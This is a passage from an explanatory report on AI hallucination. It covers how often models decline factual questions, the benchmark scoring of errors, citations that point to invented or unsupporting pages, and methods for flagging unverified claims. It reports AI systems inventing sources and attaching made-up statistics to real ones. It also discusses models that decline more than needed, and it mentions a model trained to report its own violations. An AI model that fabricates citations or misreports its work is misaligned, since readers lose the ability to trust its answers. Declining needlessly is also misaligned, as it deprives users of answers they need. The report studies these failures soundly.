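The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on the assumed shape of the distributions at the very top of the scale. A real model may have a large group of answers there that are almost all correct. Still, a developer who promises an error rate of 5% should say which of the two rates they mean, because the two are far apart.

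The 52% loss also reflects a very cautious setting, equivalent on these distributions to a correctness threshold of about 82%. Under the answering rule, that threshold is best only for someone who considers an error about four and a half times as bad as a correct answer is good. A lower threshold is better for anyone who minds errors less, and it would lose fewer correct answers.

The share of correct answers lost also depends on the starting error rate. A model that starts with 10% errors needs to remove only half of them to reach 5%, and if it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers equally well, it would lose about 20% of its correct answers. Teaching a model more facts therefore means it loses fewer correct answers by declining, unless the remaining errors are harder to detect.

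An AUROC of 0.71 is realistic. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. One study averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when writing biographies. These models are old, but the 0.811 that Nguyen and colleagues found inside open-weight models this year is in the same range.

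Yona and colleagues suspect that this limit is hard to remove. Probes tend to work poorly on new kinds of questions, and some false answers come with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained a model to report its own misconduct. The model learned to report deliberate violations but not hallucinations, perhaps because it had no internal sign that anything was wrong.

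The opposing view is that models contain more information about what is true than current methods can extract, so better probes would raise the AUROC. Yona and colleagues doubt this, because it would require a signal of truth that covers even the rarest facts. Their evidence shows that telling correct answers from incorrect ones is difficult, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much methods can improve. They would rather have models hedge uncertain answers than withhold them.

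### Three ways to count errors

Results from an older pair of models show how much a reported error rate depends on what is counted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
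|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The newer model answered 2 percentage points fewer questions correctly than o4-mini and 49 points fewer incorrectly, so it avoided about 25 errors for each correct answer it lost. Declining at random would have avoided only about three errors per correct answer lost, because o4-mini was wrong about three times as often as it was right. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would still rank the newer model below o4-mini.

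Even so, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The comparison may also understate how many correct answers are lost by declining. If the newer model knew more facts than the older one, it may have withheld many correct answers but made up for them with others that the older model would have missed.

### Current models

The best current evidence on declining comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each had one short, exact answer, such as the county that contained a farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

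The models have no web access or other tools. The prompt tells them it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 in October, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising ambiguous or mistaken ones. Models score about 2 points lower on this version on average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once.

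If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partly correct and $a$ not attempted, the two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The second measure, shown in the last row of the o4-mini table, is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than declined questions. A model that got 98% of questions right and 2% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

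A model that knows very little can therefore have a low rate. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model. OpenAI's article explains that declining can be easier for a model with modest knowledge. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in it, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

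The next table shows the published percentages as approximate counts per 1,000 questions. The figures for both Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the 1 November leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other figures.

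| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 24% | 69% |

Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, but only about a fifth of its answers are wrong. These models still differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly but makes nearly five times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon.

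Which of them is better depends on the cost of an error. Fable 5.1 gives 100 more correct answers than Carbon and 174 more wrong ones. If an error costs $L$ times what a correct answer is worth, Carbon is the better choice when

$$174\,L > 100, \quad\text{or}\quad L > 0.57$$

Because the published figures are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.6. Few people who rely on factual answers would consider an error only half as bad as a correct answer is good, so Carbon is the better choice for most such uses. Opus 5.5 lies almost exactly on the line between the two and is never clearly the best.

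Argon is even more cautious than Carbon. It gives 100 fewer correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones, so it is better only when one wrong answer does more harm than about four correct answers do good. That might be true for someone checking the capacity limit of a lift, but Argon declines too much for most other questions.

Newer models have overtaken Fable 5.1 on recall. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) places Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. As the table shows, accuracy alone is not enough for a comparison with Carbon. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and its top-tier subscribers on 10 November.

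There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the older version of the test a month earlier, so 4% is surprisingly low. The new questions might explain the drop, but GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. The prompt also invites models to decline, which most users don't do, so the same models may guess more in everyday conversation. Having only one run per model matters less, since ten repeated runs of the original test gave almost identical scores.

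### How the scoring treats a model that always declines

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which assumes that $L = 1$ and puts the threshold at 50%. A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in 2025, when only three scored above zero. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score around 50, so this is largely no longer a problem among the top-ranked models.

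Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, still rewards models for declining. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. A model that declined every question would get the full 5. GPT-5 at its high setting would have gotten slightly less, about 4.9, based on its 2025 results of 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. Carbon would get about 10.3 and Fable 5.1 would get about 8.4, so the formula still ranks capable models sensibly.

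### Can a model be both accurate and careful?

Yona and colleagues claimed in May 2026 that no model combined high accuracy with few errors. They based this on results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. Most leading models seldom declined and made many errors. Those that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. The researchers attributed this trade-off to weak discrimination.

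The April leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score of 20 implies that about 37% of its responses were wrong. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score, 33.

Six months later, Carbon matched GPT-5.5's accuracy with about an eighth as many errors, on a version of the test where most models score slightly lower. Carbon is both accurate and careful by last spring's standards, so the empirical claim is out of date for this kind of question. SimpleQA Verified is a different test, though, and its results may differ.

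The loss of correct answers from declining also fell across Google's successive models. On the original version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got about 550 questions in 1,000 right and 220 wrong. Argon got 500 right and 75 wrong, so it gave 9% fewer correct answers and made 66% fewer errors. For the same cut in errors, the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would have lost about 36% of its correct answers. Carbon then gained 10 points of accuracy over Argon on version 1.1 but made 25 more errors per 1,000 questions.

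This comparison doesn't isolate discrimination, because the models also differ in knowledge. Carbon loses a correct answer whenever it declines a question it would have got right, and counting those losses would require making it answer everything. But we can get a rough bound by supposing that it would then get 75% right, well above the 68% of the most accurate model on the November leaderboard. On that assumption, declining cuts Carbon's errors from 25% to 4.6% and loses 23% of its correct answers. In the simulation, almost the same cut in errors lost 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, so Carbon's discrimination would be better than that. If Carbon would get less than 75% right, its discrimination is better still.

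So Carbon probably separates its good answers from its bad ones more sharply than the methods that Yona and colleagues reviewed. It is also a counterexample to their view that models have improved mainly by learning more facts. That view fitted the 2025 results well, because Jackson and colleagues found that larger models recalled more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Argon improved on its predecessor while recalling slightly less.

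These results do not contradict their more basic conjecture that a model cannot perfectly separate its correct answers from its errors. From Argon to Carbon to Fable 5.1, the number of correct answers rises, but so does the number of wrong ones. Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions without a fully correct or incorrect answer, and a user who needed those answers would have to look elsewhere.

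### Questions that have no answer

These figures all concern questions with a known answer, where declining can lose a correct answer. Other questions rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or have no known answer. Declining them, or asking what the user meant, loses no correct answers, so a model has no good reason to guess.

Models often guess at unanswerable questions, as Sadi and colleagues found when they removed the subject from each of their questions. AbstentionBench, the collection of tests on which Pan and colleagues tried their method, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. Yona and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that reasoning models had become worse at declining. They also cite a study in which longer reasoning widened the gap between models' performance on answerable and unanswerable questions.

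Their explanation is that training rewards a model for carrying its reasoning through to an answer. If a problem is missing a number, a model trained this way may supply one itself and continue. If they are right, rewarding the model for declining could correct this.

The newer results offer some indirect support. Argon and Carbon both ran at a high reasoning setting and had the two lowest hallucination rates on the November leaderboard, so extended reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess. But AA-Omniscience includes only unambiguous questions with a single correct answer. A model could score very well by learning which facts it lacks and still fail to notice that a question makes no sense.

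## Does a cited source make an answer reliable?

A citation is much better evidence that a relevant page exists than that the claim is true. Retrieval still helps, because it can often answer questions that an assistant would otherwise decline, and a citation lets the user check the answer. With search, leading models now get almost all simple factual questions right. In long research reports, though, the cited page often doesn't contain the claim attached to it. In one comparison from May 2026, the sources that leading models cited supported only 39% to 77% of their claims.

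### From question to citation

When a user asks how many people died in the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the assistant first decides whether to search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Developers' standing instructions explain some of the variation between models. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634.

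Errors can enter at every step when an assistant uses search to answer a question. The assistant turns the question into one or more short queries, such as "Myanmar earthquake death toll". A search engine returns a list of pages, and the system puts passages from some of them into the model's prompt. The model writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, and attaches web addresses to some of its sentences.

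| Error | How it enters | Earthquake example |
|---|---|---|
| No such page | The model makes up an address instead of copying one | A plausible news address that never existed |
| Dead link | The search engine lists a page that has since gone | A real article that its publisher has removed |
| Off-topic page | The query is too vague, or the system selects a poor match | An article about a different earthquake |
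| Page does not support the claim | The model adds or changes a fact, or attaches the wrong link | An article on this earthquake that gives no death toll |
| Page supports the claim but is wrong or out of date | The system selects a bad source | An article from the first day, with an early count |

The errors lower in the table are harder to notice. A user can find the first two by clicking the link, the third by glancing at the page, the fourth by reading it, and the fifth only by consulting another source.

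Some claims have no citation. Amani and colleagues found that some of these came from pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Others had no basis in the search results and probably came from the model's memory. The claims with no basis in the search results scored poorly for factual accuracy, and a claim flag could mark them.

### Invented, dead and off-topic links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research queries. Eight of the systems were chat models with search, and two were research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report. If an address failed to open, the researchers looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the address as a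 dead link if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses failed to open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5% of its addresses. Most of its failed addresses belonged to real pages that had gone offline, which suggests that it had found them through a search. For four OpenAI chat models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, so they had probably never existed.

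Failure rates also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology in a second test with three models and 168,021 addresses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17.4% in medicine, where a bad citation can do more harm than in most fields.

The true figures for invented addresses could be lower than those Rao and colleagues report, although they describe theirs as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented if it later went offline. The models are also old, and newer ones do better. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports one failure in 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4.

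Leading models' citations are also mostly on topic. Onweller and colleagues found that the share was 81% to 96%. Specialised systems can be much worse. *BizSage* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports an audit of 20 literature surveys written by the research agent InternAgent-1.5. About 40% of the agent's genuine references came from unrelated fields.

### Pages that do not support the claim

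Onweller and colleagues drew 130 research queries from two existing collections and had 14 models write reports with web search and linked citations. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. A language model then judged each sentence against the cited page. A sentence passed if the page supported its facts or was consistent with them, and failed if the page contradicted them, lacked them or left them uncertain.

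The table shows seven of the 11 frontier models, including the best and the worst for support.

| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
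| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited source supports the sentence, so a true sentence can fail. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5. The three open-weight models scored between 24% and 51% and produced a usable cited report for at most 40% of queries.

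Some of the failures may come from the method. If a passage has one link at the end, the program applies it to every unlinked sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge received only 5,000 characters of a page, fewer than a thousand words, when deciding whether the page was on topic. If the same limit applied to the check for support, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

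The samples also appear to be about 30 queries per model, not 130, because every published success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, for example, is 83.3%, which is 25 out of 30 but does not match any whole number out of 130. With samples this small, differences of a few points between models mean little.

Even so, a test with a more thorough judge found similar rates. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and told them to cite sources. Their judge can download the full text of a source, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant passages. On a sample of about 120 claims, its decisions about whether the sources supported the claims matched the human consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

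On the research questions, with search on, the cited source did not support 29.5% of claims from Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.6% of claims from GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Onweller and colleagues reported 23.2% for Opus 4.5 and 41.2% for GPT-5.2. The questions and settings differed, but truncated pages probably don't explain most of the failures.

Short answers have the same problem. In 2026, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results. Search Engine Land reported that across 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully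 supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

### More searching, less support

A model's citations can become less reliable when it is allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, their measure of search depth. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the rate at which cited sources supported the models' claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources.

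The size of this effect is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with very small samples. Opus 4.6's three scores at ten tool calls were 92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4%, which match 36, 36 and 29 citations out of 39. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% could be as few as 11 citations out of 14. Its support also changed fairly little between 10 and 100 calls, from 46% to 37%, so most of the fall came before 10 calls and after 100. Longer searches may also produce longer passages between links, in which case the rule for pairing sentences with links would lower the score even if the model cited sources just as accurately.

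Still, these results give no evidence that a report with more sources is better supported. Rao and colleagues' results also give no evidence that links are more likely to open when a model cites more of them. GPT-5.1 cited about 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited about 11 and 4.2% failed.

### Where unsupported claims arise

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems. These systems divide the work among several components, each a language model with its own instructions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher extracts and summarises material from web pages, a researcher turns it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The components may therefore rewrite a fact several times before it reaches the user.

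The researchers compared each component's sentences with the material it had received. They looked for four errors: inventing a fact, relying on material that had no citation, leaving out the citation, and citing too few sources to cover the sentence. A language model labelled the sentences, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences.

Errors were much more common when a system combined several pages than when it copied or summarized a single page. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied word for word from one page were faulty, because they had lost context they needed. By comparison, 62.0% of sentences in the searcher's summaries of several pages and 70.8% of sentences in the researcher's notes were faulty. In another system, MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in single-page summaries were faulty. The components run on different models, so the number of pages may not account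 for the whole difference.

In AI-Q's final reports, citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the user, although it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source. A developer can restore a dropped source without changing the text.

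The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs on a smaller model and had a more serious fault. Invented facts made up 95% of the errors in its reports. The orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a real source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's citations supported only 7.1% of its claims.

### Pages that are wrong or out of date

An answer can match its source exactly and still be false, and journalists are well placed to notice this in news. They graded 2,709 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions.

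They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the source didn't support and answers with no source at all. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers.

One of Gemini's answers contained two of the errors in the table. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France segment as evidence. It linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. Correcting the link would have fixed the citation, but the answer would still have relied on satire.

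Assistants had more trouble with news stories whose facts were still changing. Even excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Out-of-date pages are one likely reason for the difference.

These figures may not reflect ordinary use today. The prompts asked assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and journalists judged how the assistants treated their own employers' work. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%. The 2025 study seems to have no successor, and the EBU was still relying on it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public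 service media* (2026).

Newer systems' choice of sources is still a concern. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites. Amani and colleagues found that each assistant's search engine strongly favours particular sites, so several citations in one answer may not be independent confirmation.

### How much search lowers error rates

Search helps most with simple facts. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so there is little room to improve. Without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, got only 22% right in OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini. Part of that gap is due to model size, but most of it is probably due to search.

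Another experiment shows what retrieval could achieve if it always found the right passage. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four models, each at two reasoning settings, on 2,925 questions about scientists. Given only the scientists' names, the models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. When the prompt also contained the scientists' profiles, the error rate fell to at most 3.4%, and to zero in six of the eight settings. Real searches return longer and messier material, so we can't expect them to do as well.

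The gains were smaller on the harder questions in HalluHard. Each conversation had three turns, and a second model wrote the follow-up questions. The table shows the percentage of claims whose source did not exist or did not support them. For programming, it shows the percentage of responses that used a non-existent package or function.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5: no search / search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: no search / search |
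|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 / 33.0 | 33.5 / 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 / 29.6 | 75.3 / 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 / 29.2 | 74.0 / 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 / 29.0 | 32.2 / 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 / 30.2 | 53.8 / 38.2 |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming. These rates overstate how often the models said something false, because the models had to cite sources even when they couldn't search, and a true claim with a misremembered reference counted as an error.

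On research questions, search removed a much larger share of false references than of content the cited source didn't support. With search, GPT-5.2's false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, while unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason may be that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. Within a conversation, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

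The benefit of search was also uneven on ordinary prompts. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search switched off. A language model scored the answers' factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Search raised the average from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most often, the average fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, and its answers became a little more complete but less relevant. The scores are rough, since the scoring model came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

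When models chose to answer without searching, their answers scored between 3.85 and 4.42 on average, higher than when they searched. Models may be fairly good at recognising when they don't need to search, but those prompts may also have been easier.

### Repairs that work

The simplest fix is to check that every link opens. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests an address and looks for an archived copy, then let them correct their own citations. Failing links fell from 16.0% to 2.4% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The figures after correction are the sum of dead and probably invented links in the paper's breakdown. Its headline figures are below 1% for all three models.) Another 10% to 20% could not be classified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits, but 89% of the 600 that were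 checked more closely were live. The model also has to act on the results, and GPT-5 nano, a very small model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways to reduce unsupported claims in AI-Q. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the cited pages. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%, without lowering the quality of the reports. The test had only 50 queries and standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for some of the gain. The copied passages also raised citation precision, a measure of how well the citations fit the text, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

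Developers can also show the exact quotation next to each claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the cited page, without relying on a language model's judgement. Readers can compare the claim with the quotation without opening the page. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic offers developers a feature that points to the exact characters in a source document. But a genuine quotation can be misleading out of context, and it may not support the claim beside it.

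To catch citations that don't support their claims, the system has to check the cited passages before it displays the answer. It splits the draft into separate claims, fetches each cited page, finds the relevant passages and has a second model judge whether they support the claim. It can then rewrite, remove or mark any claim that fails. Fan and colleagues' judge uses similar steps on finished answers, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how accurate such a check could be.

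Suppose a draft has 100 cited claims and 30 lack support. If the checker misjudges about 12% of both supported and unsupported claims, it will remove about 26 of the 30 unsupported claims and about 8 of the 70 supported ones. Fewer than 4 of the remaining 65 claims would lack support, so the share of unsupported claims would fall from 30% to about 6%. A real checker may misjudge one kind of claim more often than the other, and it would do worse if its errors resembled those of the model that wrote the draft.

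The check adds time and cost, though the searches are cheap. Fan and colleagues spent about $0.11 on searches to judge ten responses, plus the cost of running the judging model. Search also doesn't always make up for a weak checking model. In tests with five Qwen3 models, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search made them better at detecting, locating and correcting false statements. Weaker models gained the most, but even with search they could still do worse than the best models without it.

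Even an accurate checker of this kind can't detect errors in the source. If an assistant copies an early death toll from an article about the Myanmar earthquake, the claim will pass because the article supports it. To catch this, the system would also need to check the article's date and search for later reports.

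## Can an assistant mark the claims that it cannot verify?

An assistant can mark many of its false claims, but if one claim in ten is false, more than half of the marks from current detectors would fall on true claims. The wording of a mark matters too, because "could not verify" can describe three different situations. Suppose an answer about the 2025 Myanmar earthquake contains these claims:

| Situation | Example claim | What the mark should tell the reader |
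|---|---|---|
| Sources contradict the claim | The earthquake struck in April | The date in the news reports, with a link |
| The search found no source | A school in a particular village collapsed | That the system looked and found nothing |
| No available source could settle it | Fewer people would have died if it had struck at night | That this is a judgement |

A contradiction is strong evidence that the claim is wrong, unless the sources themselves disagree. In that case, *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents should show the conflict rather than hide it. A failed search is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how easy a source would be to find if the claim were true. Few newspapers would report the collapse of one village school, so finding nothing about it means little. The claim about a night-time earthquake need not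 be wrong, and more searching won't settle it.

### Gemini's coloured statements

Search Engine Land reported that Google added such marks to its assistant when Gemini was still called Bard, at first only in English. The user pressed a button under a finished answer, and the system searched the web and coloured individual statements. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page on design guidelines for AI products, lists the progress messages shown during the check, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed".

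According to an earlier Google help page, green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant. A statement stayed uncoloured if there was too little information to evaluate it or if it wasn't meant as fact.

Orange therefore gave the same warning for a wrong date and for a claim about an obscure village school. Uncoloured statements were arguably worse, since a reader could easily assume that they had passed the check. A green link was closer to a second opinion than to a citation, because Gemini had not necessarily used the linked page.

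Google may have dropped Gemini's Double-check feature. Google's current help article, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers only links to sources and related content, not double-checking. But a Google safety page describes Double-check as built-in fact checking, and the company doesn't appear to have announced removing it. A list of sources can't replace the feature because it doesn't show which statements failed the check.

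### From an answer to separate claims

To mark claims, a system first has to split the answer into pieces that can each be true or false, usually with a language model. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that states Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, his office and what he was best known for. The sentence says he was born in Idaho, but he was born in Kentucky, so only the birthplace needs a mark.

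Next, the system sets aside the claims that nobody could check. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted GPT-4's claims by hand into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. They accepted the factual and subjective claims and counted the unverifiable and false ones as failures. That is reasonable for a system that removes claims, but a system that explains its marks would need to distinguish unverifiable claims from false ones.

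The system then tests each remaining claim. If a claim fails, the system can mark, correct or remove it, or soften it with a phrase such as "some reports suggest". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews two methods that rewrite the draft. RARR searches for evidence and revises claims that disagree with it, but a well-supported edit can still change the answer's intended meaning. CoVe makes the model write questions about its own draft and then revise it, so the check draws on the same knowledge as the draft.

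### Comparison with retrieved text

The most direct test is to search for each claim and compare it with the results. An entailment model, a small language model trained for this comparison, classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. This is the only one of the three kinds of test that can distinguish a contradicted claim from one without a source. The other two each produce a single doubt score, which could justify a mark such as "the model may be guessing" but nothing more specific.

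*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares small entailment models with larger language models prompted to score each claim. The entailment method that compared a claim with the whole reference document at once did as well as the larger models or better. The paper reports that it used over 100 times less computation. However, the paper's estimates for a single call show a difference of about 29 times against gpt-oss-20b, so the larger figure probably depends on having the language model score each claim several times. The researchers supplied the right reference text, so the results exclude errors from bad searches.

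Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give a better indication of how the whole process performs in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label data for a different kind of detector. To test the labels, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The search-based checker found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details left unchanged. For a checker that answers only yes or no, those rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.82. Newer models would probably do better.

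The drawback, as Obeso and colleagues point out, is that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. The system also has to wait for a complete sentence before it can start checking.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, turns this into a number. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one, and measures how widely the answers are spread. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

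$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small Qwen model answering a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The model wrote "D", and its probabilities for the next word fragment showed almost no uncertainty. Five repeated attempts gave D, A, B, D and C. The answer shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy $H$ of 1.92 bits, while unanimous answers would give zero. The variation between attempts showed that the model was guessing, which the word-by-word probabilities had not shown.

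For a long answer, the system can instead generate alternative versions and count how many contain each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto used five alternatives.

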